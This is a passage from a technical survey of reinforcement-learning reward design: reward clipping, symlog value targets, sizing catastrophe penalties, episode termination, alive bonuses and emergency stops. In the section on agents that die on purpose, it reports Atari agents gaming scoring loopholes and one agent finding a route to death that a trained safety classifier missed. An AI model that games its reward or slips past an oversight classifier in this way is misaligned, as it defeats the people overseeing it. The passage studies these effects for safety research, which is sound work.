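Symlog, defined as symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), is a stronger curve of the same kind. Murphy explains that DreamerV3 uses it when predicting rewards and values. DreamerV3 is an agent that trains its policy on imagined runs generated from a learned model of the environment. Symlog turns a loss of 100 into −4.6 and a loss of 10,000 into −9.2, so a loss 100 times larger counts only about twice as much.

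Symlog distorts a gamble if the network averages outcomes on the log scale and then converts the result to points, but not if it averages the points themselves. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which presents DreamerV3, lists a "symexp twohot loss" among its changes (symexp is the inverse of symlog). In a two-hot scheme, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, called buckets, and each target is split between the two nearest buckets. With buckets at −10 and −5, a target of −7 puts a weight of 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second, which average to −7. In the symexp version, the buckets are spaced exponentially but their values are in actual points, so the probability-weighted average is the true mean.

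The choice between a safe reward of 1 and the gamble with a true mean of −7.3 shows how much the method matters. All values are in points, converted back where necessary.

| Treatment of rewards | Value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None, scaling by a constant, or Pop-Art | −7.3 | safe |
| Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 | 0.8 | safe |
| Rewards in full, errors clipped | 2.89 | risky |
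| The curve h | −0.16 | safe |
| Symlog, averaged on the log scale | 1.19 | risky |
| Two-hot, averaged in points | −7.3 | safe |

With the curve h, the agent makes the right choice here, but only narrowly. If the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 5%, the risky action still has a true mean of −2.15, but the agent values it at 1.14 and takes it.

Atari results provide little evidence about this bias. The original games are deterministic, as Castro points out, although researchers now often add randomness by making the console sometimes repeat an action. De la Cruz and colleagues tested h on six games, of which only Pong has negative rewards, and none of those are below −1. Pohlen and colleagues beat the average human on 40 of 42 games, but they also raised the discount factor to 0.999 and used human demonstrations, so the result can't be credited to h alone.

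### The test of DreamerV3's methods in PPO

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, compared several of these methods with clipping. They added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and trained agents on 57 Atari games, where the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. They ran the games with and without clipping and compared median scores relative to a human player. When testing single techniques, they ran each game three times.

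With clipping on, the techniques did not improve PPO, and some made it slightly worse. With clipping off, all of them together recovered most of the performance PPO had lost, but it still scored slightly lower than with clipping alone. Symlog helped by far the most. When Sullivan and colleagues removed one technique at a time, only removing symlog hurt the Atari scores. They concluded that clipping is a simple baseline that is "hard to beat".

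That is a fair argument for clipping for an engineer who wants good Atari scores. It is weaker as evidence about losses, because so few of the 57 games have large ones. This version of PPO also uses the form of symlog that picks the risky action in the table above, averaging on the log scale before converting to points.

Two-hot buckets can also bring back a floor, because the network can't predict a value below its lowest bucket. Sullivan and colleagues set the range at ±15,000 for unclipped games without symlog. With symlog, the lowest bucket corresponds to about −485 million. When they narrowed the range to 1 in Breakout, the agent's score dropped only a little. An agent can evidently play some games well with badly truncated values, so a good score doesn't prove that its values are right.

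DreamerV3 also divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles. Division keeps a rare disaster in proportion to everything else. A disaster that happens in fewer than 5% of cases also hardly affects the scale, so its penalty stays very large compared with ordinary rewards.

### Clipping in current Atari research

Castro's 2025 paper still lists reward clipping among the choices that turn an Atari game into a formal learning problem. It gives the same reasons as in 2013, that clipping allows shared settings across games and makes numerical optimization easier. By 2025, many researchers regarded the benchmark as saturated, and some agents could beat humans after less than two hours of play.

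Researchers normally report the full, undiscounted score even when they train on clipped, discounted rewards, so readers can see when clipping has taught an agent the wrong thing. But they usually combine the games into a single figure, such as the median score relative to humans, and a median over 57 games barely changes if an agent misses every gate in Skiing. Castro recommends analysing results game by game and stating exactly how the code maps onto the formal problem, which would include whether the rewards were clipped.

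## Capped penalties: how large a penalty must be to deter a catastrophe

An engineer who leaves rewards unclipped still has to decide how large the penalty for a catastrophe should be. In Atari games, the designers decided this when they wrote the scoring. For a delivery robot or a self-driving car, someone has to choose the penalty, and in training a catastrophe lowers the agent's reward by that amount and no more. If the catastrophe is rare, a penalty of 10 or 100 may be far too small, even when the reward for a delivery is only 1.

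### Rare catastrophes need large penalties

Suppose a shortcut earns the agent g more than the safe action, and with probability p it also causes a catastrophe that carries a penalty P. On average the shortcut is then worth g − pP more than the safe action, so the agent avoids it only if

P > g/p.

Suppose a shortcut gains an agent 0.5 in reward but risks a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 500 to deter the agent. If the chance is one in a million, the penalty must exceed 500,000. A penalty of 10 deters the agent only if the chance is greater than one in 20.

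Suppose training ends the episode when the warehouse robot falls and caps the penalty at 10. The robot then takes the ramp whenever its chance of falling is below about 1 in 280. But the warehouse loses 140 when the robot falls, so the ramp is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1 in 3,600. Between those two risks, the robot takes the ramp even though the warehouse would be better off on average if it didn't.

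Delay raises the threshold further. If the catastrophe comes k steps after the gain, discounting multiplies the penalty by γᵏ and the condition becomes P > g/(pγᵏ). At γ = 0.99, the example's threshold of 500 rises to about 553 for a delay of 10 steps, 1,366 for 100 steps and 76,000 for 500 steps.

The engineer also needs to know how large g can get. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty can't guarantee the permitted choice when the possible gains have no upper limit, and gives the size needed when there is a limit. Clipping rewards from above helps limit the gains. If every ordinary reward lies between 0 and 1, then at γ = 0.99 no action can gain the agent more than 100 over another, so for any given probability some finite penalty is large enough.

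### A penalty that guarantees safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for tasks whose rewards lie in a known range. Thomas, Luo and Ma call a state irrecoverable if failure hasn't happened yet but no action can prevent it, as when a car driving toward a pedestrian is going too fast to stop in time. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state, and they assume that failure then follows within H steps.

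In their version of the task, a failure traps the agent in a state that pays −C on every later step. Write r_min and r_max for the smallest and largest rewards the agent can get before that. The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then −C forever. This is worth [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
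2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever, so it can get at least r_min on every step. This is worth r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The first value is below the second whenever C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.106. A penalty of 0.106 on every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 0.106/(1 − 0.99), or about 10.6. At the moment of choice, a penalty of 10.6 ten steps away is worth about 9.6, which is also the most a doomed agent can collect in its last ten steps.

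Clipping rewards at −1 rules out the single penalty of 10.6 but doesn't change the penalties of 0.106 per step, so the guarantee still holds if training keeps counting rewards after the failure. Thomas and colleagues get the same effect without simulating those later steps. Their algorithm ends the episode at a failure and gives the failed state a value of −C/(1 − γ) instead of the usual zero.

Even when the penalty is spread over time, it may have to exceed the clipping limit. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the required C passes 1 when H reaches 69. If ordinary rewards can also be as low as −1, the worst safe future gives −1 on every step, so C has to exceed 1 for every H and no penalty within the clipping range is large enough.

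The bound is sufficient, but often much larger than necessary, because it allows for a safe agent that earns nothing and a doomed agent that earns the maximum reward until the episode ends. Suppose instead that a safe agent can always earn at least 0.5 per step, for a discounted return of at least 50 at γ = 0.99. This exceeds the doomed agent's 9.56, so the engineer needs no penalty beyond ending the episode.

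The proof also assumes that an action always has the same result. It covers a robot that is certain to fall within ten steps of a bad move, but not one that falls one time in a thousand. For the second robot, if the risky action earns 1 on every step forever unless it fails, and the safe action earns nothing, the same worst-case reasoning gives a single penalty of about 110,000 instead of 10.6. This is g/p again, with g close to 100 and a small correction for the ten-step delay.

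Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. Its agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict ten steps ahead, and the algorithm recomputes C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. In the theory, the agent judges each action by the worst next state possible under its model. They found this too conservative in practice and harmful to exploration, so their algorithm averages over several models, and the proof no longer applies to it. On four simulated robots, they report performance comparable to that of several existing safety methods, with far fewer failures. Three of the four tasks normally pay a constant bonus for staying upright, which they removed because the bonus alone would have rewarded safety.

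*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Such an agent can't try an action to discover that it has overestimated the action's value, so the method keeps estimated values low for both unsafe actions and actions the data don't cover.

### Short-sighted agents need larger penalties

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result about penalties in tasks without randomness. If failure always arrives within some fixed time once it has become unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and earns as much as any safe policy could. Raising the penalty further doesn't change what the optimal policy does from states where it can still avoid failure. A cap above this threshold is therefore harmless in such tasks.

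However, their threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure, measured against how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Thomas and colleagues' bound has the same property. For rewards from 0 to 1, it gives these single penalties:

| Steps from unsafe action to failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 |

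Looking further ahead doesn't always lower the threshold. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 per unit of time while falling, until it hits the ground and breaks. It can also drive to the far end of the shelf, where the reward is 0. Crossing the whole shelf takes 5 units and the fall takes 1. The weight on future rewards falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over each period of length τ, so a larger τ makes the robot more far-sighted.

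With τ = 1, the robot stays on the shelf if the penalty for breaking is above 4.4. With τ = 0.2, the threshold rises to 59 because the robot gives almost no weight to the impact. With τ = 10, the threshold is 5.4, slightly higher than at τ = 1, because the robot gives more weight to the low-reward trip along the shelf. Massiani and colleagues conclude that an engineer who can choose between two warning signs of the same failure should penalize the earlier one.

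The required penalty depends just as much on the other rewards in the task. The second example is a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward is 1 for holding the target orbit, any failure penalty above zero is enough. When the satellite gets the 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the required penalty is 111, because a satellite passing through that height on its way to failure also collects the reward. A reward function that instead deducts reward for high speed and thruster use needs a failure penalty of 136. In both cases, extra rewards meant to make learning easier have made a modest penalty unsafe.

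A penalty works poorly when an engineer wants to allow a small risk of failure. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, with γ = 0.1, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of 1 and fail on the next step. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10 the two options have equal value, so a policy that fails every time is as good as one that fails 10% of the time. No penalty makes the 10% policy the only optimal one. Separate limits on expected cost, covered in a later section, address this need directly.

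Penalties also stop being useful when failure is unavoidable. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason within a cost limit, proves that raising the penalty indefinitely removes violations if some policy can avoid them. If none can, every policy receives the penalty, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. The paper suggests basing the limit on the costs of correct answers that an existing model has already produced, so that the limit is known to be achievable. Massiani and colleagues expect penalizing failure to worsen the resulting policy in tasks where random disturbances make some failures inevitable.

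### The smallest sufficient penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as possible, whatever the task's other rewards. Because outcomes can depend on chance, it defines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability can't be brought to zero. Its tasks have no discounting, and an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state.

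The answer depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, in expected steps, that the agent can take to reach an end state under any policy that is certain to reach one. Controllability, written κ here, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when actions have certain results and approaches 0 as chance takes over. The penalty they propose is

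(r_max − r_min) × D/κ,

or −r_min if that is larger. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, a diameter of 20 and controllability of 1, the penalty is 22. If chance lowers controllability to 0.1, it is 220.

This too is a version of g/p. An agent can gain at most (r_max − r_min)D by ending unsafely, which is the full range of rewards on every step for as long as an episode can last. Controllability takes the place of p, the difference in the probability of catastrophe between the two choices.

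In 2023 the group presented the formula as the exact threshold. In a revised version, *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) use diameter and controllability only to set lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty. They also state that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method.

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use a simple substitute in their practical algorithm. The penalty for an unsafe ending is the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far for any state. They recommend this rule because it works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

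The 2023 experiments compared the learned penalty with a small fixed one. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazards, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. TRPO, a standard algorithm, learned to collect reward quickly in short runs that often ended in a collision. So did two algorithms that place a separate limit on collisions. When the learned penalty replaced the −1, TRPO collided far less often. It also collected less reward, because the task rewarded movement toward the goal and the safer routes were longer.

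A penalty equal to the difference between the highest and lowest values is large enough to deter an action that is certain to fail, but it may be too small to deter one that rarely fails. If that difference is 100, the agent still does better by taking a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure that gains it more than 0.1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect accidents to correct this, since each one can lower the lowest estimate and so raise the penalty. In a small grid world with lava, the learned penalty grew as the agent's moves became less reliable. However, the least reliable setting replaced half of the agent's moves with random ones, so accidents were common, and the test provides little evidence about very rare ones.

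### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Researchers who train driving agents have mostly set their penalties by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues asked how the rewards in ten papers from 2017 to 2020 were designed. They received explanations for eight, and in every case the researchers had adjusted the rewards until the car learned to drive acceptably.

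Knox and colleagues first compared a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten reward functions came with enough detail to calculate both returns, and the crash had the higher return under seven of those nine.

The two that passed this test still failed the comparison with drunk teenage drivers described in the opening section, as did the other seven.

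A made-up example shows how a penalty that looks reasonable can be far too small. Suppose a car receives a reward of 100 for a 10-kilometre trip, spread evenly along the route, and nothing while parked. A crash penalty of 100 cancels the reward for one trip, so a car that averages more than 10 kilometres between crashes still gets more reward by driving than by staying parked. If the designer wants driving to be the better choice only when the car crashes less than once per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty must cancel the reward for 100,000 kilometres of driving. That distance is 10,000 trips, so the penalty must be 1,000,000.

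Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations, although nearly all of the papers used it in training. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game.

Designers have a practical reason to use lenient penalties. A car that has just started to learn crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 1,000,000 its best policy would be not to drive, and it might never move enough to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The second suggestion fits the g/p condition, because as crashes become rarer, the penalty has to grow to keep the same influence on the agent's choices. A designer who stops raising the penalty once the car drives acceptably leaves it at a size that suited a worse driver.

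### Why a sufficient penalty can still fail in training

These thresholds apply to the optimal policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values. Their proof fails in that case because the network's estimates for safe and doomed states affect each other.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested large penalties on Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). They labelled certain events as catastrophes, such as shooting one's own shields in Space Invaders, and trained some agents with only a penalty to deter these events. In Space Invaders, reward clipping prevented them from setting a large enough penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, they could make the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could get in a game, and the agents still caused catastrophes at a low but persistent rate.

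One obstacle is that rare events take many trials to learn about. Take the shortcut that gains 0.5 and fails one time in a thousand, with a penalty of 1,000, twice the threshold. Its true average is −0.5, but each try yields either 0.5 or about −1,000. The standard deviation is about 32, so it takes about 16,000 tries to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.25. More than a third of agents that try the shortcut 1,000 times will see no catastrophe, so the size of the penalty makes no difference to them.

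Forgetting can also weaken the deterrent. Suppose an agent moves its estimate of the shortcut's value 1% of the way toward each new result, and a catastrophe lowers the estimate from 0.5 to −9.5. If the agent still tries the shortcut occasionally to explore, its estimate rises back above zero after about 300 harmless tries. Catastrophes are on average 1,000 tries apart, so the agent goes back to the shortcut long before it has a fair sample of the risk.

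An agent can lose its low estimate for the shortcut even while avoiding it. If the agent had a separate table entry for every action, the estimate wouldn't change until it tried the shortcut again. But a neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so updates from ordinary play also shift its estimate for the shortcut. Once the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, its recent experience contains none, so nothing corrects the estimate if it drifts upward. The agent may eventually try the shortcut again and have to relearn to avoid it.

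Raising the penalty doesn't solve this and has drawbacks. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve, and they advise using the smallest sufficient penalty. Learning also took longer with larger penalties in *ROSARL*'s test problems. Large penalties can still work well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on simulated robots in which policies trained with penalties met the safety limits and outperformed those from algorithms designed for constraints.

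*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) proposed a remedy for forgetting. As Nangue Tasse and colleagues summarize it, a second model learns to predict the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The algorithm multiplies this probability by a constant, the fear factor, and subtracts the result from the target for updating the agent's value estimates.

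With a fear factor of 1,000, the agent loses about 1 every time it takes the shortcut, instead of 1,000 once in a thousand tries. The average penalty is the same, so the fear factor still has to exceed g/p. But the penalty is now small and steady, and it continues without another catastrophe. Reward clipping doesn't limit the fear term, because the algorithm subtracts it from the target, not the reward.

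However, the second model has to estimate probabilities accurately. If it estimates the risk at one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the shortcut loses only 0.1 and is worth taking again. The model learns about catastrophes from examples, so someone has to supply enough of them and keep them in its training data after the agent stops producing new ones. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also note that the method sacrifices some optimality, perhaps because subtracting fear near every danger pushes the agent away from places it could have passed through safely.

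## Ending the episode when something goes wrong

Ending the episode at a failure takes away any reward that would have followed. Depending on the total reward remaining, this loss can be much larger than any penalty an engineer would set by hand, or close to nothing. If the remaining total would have been negative, ending the episode is a gain.

### The value of carrying on

Suppose a risky action earns the agent g more than the safe one, and with probability p it causes a failure that carries a one-off penalty P and ends the episode. Write V for the discounted value of carrying on, which is everything the agent expects to collect from the next step onward. After the safe action the agent has V ahead of it. After the risky one it has g, plus V with probability 1 − p, minus P with probability p. The difference is g − p(P + V), so the agent takes the risk when

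g > p(P + V).

This is the condition from the previous section with V added to the penalty. For an agent that earns 1 per step, with g = 2, p = 0.05 and P = 1, V is about 100 at γ = 0.99. The expected loss from the risk is then 0.05 × 101 = 5.05, which is more than g, so the agent avoids the risk. At γ = 0.9, V is about 10 and the expected loss is 0.55, so the agent takes the risk. The switch comes at about γ = 0.975.

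Without termination, the penalty P would have to exceed g/p = 40 to deter this agent. With termination, the loss of future reward is enough to deter it at γ = 0.99, even if P is zero. At γ = 0.9, P would still have to exceed about 30.

The formula leaves out the damage that the failure does in the world. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the failure does the owner 200 worth of damage and also ends the robot's work. The risk is then worth taking only for a gain above 0.05 × 300 = 15, but the agent takes it for any gain above 5.05, so it is reckless when the gain is between the two. If instead someone can stand the robot back up at a loss of 5, after which it carries on as before, the expected loss is only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The agent then turns down gains between 0.25 and 5.05 that the owner would like it to take.

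V also changes as the agent learns. An agent that still performs badly and collects 0.1 per step has a V of about 10 at γ = 0.99, so it takes the gamble that a skilled agent refuses. It may become more careful later simply because ending the episode would then forfeit more reward.

If V is −20, the expected loss from the risk is 0.05 × (1 − 20) = −0.95, so the agent takes the risky action even when g is zero. It would give up as much as 0.95 in reward for a 5% chance of ending the episode. Any agent that is penalized at each step and is unlikely to reach its goal has the same incentive.

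### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward makes no difference to which policy is best, because every policy's return rises by c/(1 − γ). In an episodic task the agent receives the constant only until the episode ends. Over T steps it adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which depends on how long the episode lasts. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short episodes, however they come to an end.

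For example, with γ = 0.99, a robot can deliver a parcel in 10 steps for a reward of 5 on the last step. It can also tip over on the first step or stand still forever. Delivery and tipping over both end the episode.

| Added to every reward | Deliver | Tip over at once | Stand still | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.57 | 0 | 0 | deliver |
| −1 | −4.99 | −1 | −100 | tip over |
| +1 | 14.1 | 1 | 100 | stand still |

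Engineers often add a small penalty per step so that the agent hurries. In this example, delivery remains the best policy as long as the penalty is below about 0.53. A bonus per step would have to be much smaller, because standing still becomes the better policy once the bonus exceeds about 0.05.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved the general statement for idealized agents that maximize expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions, and show that the agent values death exactly as it would value an inescapable state where every reward is 0. If no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death whenever another action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it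 can.

Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because the shift changes every reward except the 0 that follows death. If a designer adds c to all the other rewards, giving the terminal state a value of c/(1 − γ) preserves the original ranking of policies.

These theorems cover cases where death is certain and all rewards have the same sign. When rewards have mixed signs or failure is uncertain, the answer depends on V in the current state, as in the rule above.

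Martin and colleagues also considered an agent that has to learn how dangerous its environment is during a single life. Each risky step it survives makes the environment look safer, and only its own death could be evidence of danger. Episodic training avoids this problem because the agent starts again after a failure and the failed run stays in its data.

They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could be useful for AI safety. An agent trained on them would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself into something more dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. By the rule above, it would also accept any damage to others that didn't affect its rewards.

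### The bonus for staying upright

Simulated walking robots often receive a constant "alive" bonus for every step on which they stay upright, and the episode ends when they fall. Suppose a robot that can't walk yet receives a penalty of 0.5 per step for motor effort and a reward of 0.1 for the little ground it covers. Without the bonus, its net reward is −0.4 per step, so at γ = 0.99 staying up forever gives a return of −40. Falling stops the penalties, so the robot learns to fall. With a bonus of 1 per step, staying up forever gives a return of 60.

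The bonus is mathematically the same as a penalty for falling. Paying b on each of the T steps before a fall adds

b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × b/(1 − γ)

to the return. The first term is the same whatever the robot does, so it has no effect on the choice of policy. The second is a single charge of b/(1 − γ) at the moment of the fall. A bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99 therefore deters falls as much as a penalty of 100 would. Like the per-step penalties in the previous section, it can also survive reward clipping if the other rewards leave room for it.

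The drawback is that a robot can collect the bonus by standing still. A stride that earns 0.5 but carries a 1% risk of a fall reduces the expected bonus by about 1, so a robot with no better stride available gets the most reward by standing still.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that an alive bonus, with a reward of 1 for each step alive and 0 at death, is enough for a high score in Atari's Breakout, where longer episodes also mean more points. With negative rewards, the agent instead tries to end the episode as quickly as possible.

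### Treating a lost life as the end

Many Atari games give the player several lives, so a researcher has to decide whether losing one ends the episode. In the 2015 version of DQN, training episodes ended at each lost life, but test episodes continued until the game was over. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports the same mismatch for two later agents, Rainbow and IQN.

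If a game gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent loses a life on one step in a hundred, then at γ = 0.99 its expected discounted return is about 50 with one life left, 75 with two and 88 with three. When the episode continues until the game is over, losing the first of three lives lowers that return by about 12, the second by 25 and the last by 50. When every lost life ends the episode, each loss lowers it by 50, so the agent has as much incentive to protect its first life as its last.

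Ending the episode when a life is lost makes the agent more careful in games where the score never goes down. The algorithm assumes the future after the lost life is worth zero, when it is actually worth at least zero, so termination overstates the loss. Termination at a lost life can act as a floor only if the player would otherwise go on to lose points.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) advise against ending an episode when the agent loses a life. They grant that if episodes end only when the game is over, an agent often has trouble learning that a lost life matters, and that ending them earlier might teach it to avoid death. But earlier work had found that ending episodes early can lower scores. It also gives the agent game-specific information, although the benchmark is meant to test general methods. They recommend ending an episode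 only on the game-over signal.

*Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, found that treating lost lives as terminal helped in some of the simpler games. It says the practice does harm elsewhere because the agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life. The agent's value estimates are the same whether a lost life sends the player back to the start of a level or somewhere more useful.

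This practice has two versions that are easy to confuse. One resets the game after each lost life, so the agent rarely sees later levels. The other records the lost life as terminal in the agent's stored experience but lets the game continue. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents trained with and without the second version and concluded that their scores are not comparable.

### Agents that die on purpose

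Saunders, Sastry and colleagues describe a known case in the video game Road Runner, where the player is a bird chased by a coyote. Agents learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, because they earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in.

The scoring rules explain this behaviour, not a floor on losses. According to the Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* page, the game starts with three lives and points are the only reward, so losing a life carries no separate penalty. In their experiments, Saunders and colleagues divided the points by 100 and did not clip them. The agent could expect more points from dying and repeating Level 1 than from continuing on Level 2. Had each lost life ended the episode, dying to repeat Level 1 would have earned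 the agent nothing in training, because the repeated points would have fallen outside the episode.

Saunders and colleagues tried to block these deaths. A person watched the first four and a half hours of play and overrode any move that was about to lose a life on Level 1. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die that the classifier missed, by moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the coyote. Correcting mistakes in the classifier's training data cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The rate for an agent with no overseer was 0.005. Blocking did not remove the extra points for dying, so the agent still gained from any death that the classifier missed.

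*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that gives up lives in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. The agent lets an enemy come close and then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows it and dies, and the points for the kill are enough to win an extra life. The agent repeats this cycle instead of finishing the level.

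This too is a loophole in the scoring, since the agent regains the life and keeps earning points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes run through all the lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning several of them, and they selected agents by the game's actual score. Neither reward clipping nor a termination floor was involved.

Their training method does contain a different kind of floor. It makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays one episode with each, and builds the next network from the best 50. The other copies have no influence, however badly they score, which favors risky play that happens to succeed. The resulting policies' scores varied a lot between starting conditions. But so did those of policies from a rival method that uses the ranks of all the copies, so the cut-off may not be the cause.

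### Emergency stops

When an agent can expect positive reward from continuing, an engineer can use termination to keep it away from whole regions of its environment. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, study training with an emergency stop, or e-stop. They start from an expert policy, which need not be optimal, and mark out the states it visits. Whenever the learner leaves this set, a supervisor or an automatic trigger ends the episode. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending the episode is the largest penalty available.

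They prove that the best policy under such stops earns at least as much in the full environment as the expert does. The proof has three steps:

1. A stop can only take reward away, so any policy earns at least as much in the full environment as it does with the stops in force.
2. The expert never leaves the permitted set, so it earns the same in both.
3. The best policy with the stops in force earns at least as much there as the expert, and by step 1 it earns no less without them.

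Automatic stops built from a few demonstrations will sometimes exclude states that the expert visits. The guarantee then weakens by at most the episode length times the sum of the expert's probabilities of visiting each excluded state. If those probabilities add up to 1% and an episode lasts 200 steps, the guarantee weakens by at most 2, out of a possible 200.

Step 1 depends on rewards never being negative. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the expert needs 50 steps to finish, the expert gets a total reward of −50, while a learner that triggers the stop on its first move gets 0. The best policy in training is then to head straight for the forbidden states.

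The guarantee also concerns reward and doesn't limit how often the agent leaves the permitted set. With five steps left, the agent can lose at most 5 by being stopped, so it will accept a 10% chance of a stop for any gain above 0.5. A reward that never falls below zero also can't reflect damage, so a policy could match the expert's reward and still cause damage outside the permitted set, where it has had no practice.

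Ainsworth and colleagues tested the stops on a slippery grid with holes in it. They found the half of the states that an optimal policy was least likely to visit and replaced them with stops. Two standard algorithms then learned much faster and ended up performing only slightly worse. About 10 expert runs were enough to build a good set of stops.

In a simulated running task, many agents trained without early termination flipped a two-legged model cheetah onto its back and scooted along. Other agents were trained with episodes that ended when the cheetah got into such a position. They couldn't collect the smaller reward for scooting, and they learned to run better.

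### Handing control to a backup

Ending an episode after the damage is done can deter the agent only through rare, random events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes an algorithm that intervenes before the action happens. It estimates how much a proposed action would raise the chance of an eventual failure, compared with letting a backup policy act. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over and steers the agent to safety. The learner's data, however, record the proposed action as leading to an absorbing state (one with no exit), with a reward of −1 on arrival and 0 from then on.

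With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 1 is enough here because the intervention follows every time the agent proposes the action. The probability p of the penalty is therefore 1, and the agent doesn't collect the gain, since the −1 replaces the action's reward. The same penalty would be far too small if it were applied only when the catastrophe happened, one time in a thousand. Small probabilities now have to be considered in deciding when to intervene, rather than in setting the size of the penalty.

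Wagener and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never triggers the intervention, however small the penalty, provided that every state with a blocked action also has an allowed one. Their own rule always meets this condition when the backup uses the same actions as the learner, but it might not if the backup has a separate kill switch.

Suppose a corridor gives a reward of 1 per step for 50 steps and ends in a room where the rule blocks every action. At γ = 0.99, the corridor's discounted return is about 39 after the penalty, so the agent enters it unless another route has a higher return. Large enough rewards along the way could outweigh any finite penalty.

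The size of the penalty still matters when training doesn't find the exact optimum, which it rarely does. Wagener and colleagues prove that if a policy's return is ε below the optimum, removing the backup after training raises the chance of failure (weighted towards early steps by the discount factor) by at most ε divided by the penalty. With ε = 0.5, the maximum rise is 50 percentage points for a penalty of 1 and 5 percentage points for a penalty of 10.

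Errors in the estimated risk can also add up over time. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step can, in the worst case, add 0.1 to the guaranteed limit on failures. In the reported experiments on simulated robot tasks, far fewer runs were unsafe during training than with standard methods, and the final policy was safe to use without the backup.

### Constraints as terminations

A walking robot can damage its motors without falling over, so its engineers may want to limit torque or joint speed as well as falls. In constraints as terminations, a technique for legged robots, the algorithm assigns a termination probability δ when the robot exceeds a limit. This probability grows with the size of the violation, and the algorithm scales down the future reward as if the episode had ended with that probability. The simulated robot can keep walking, so the training data still include what happens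 after the violation.

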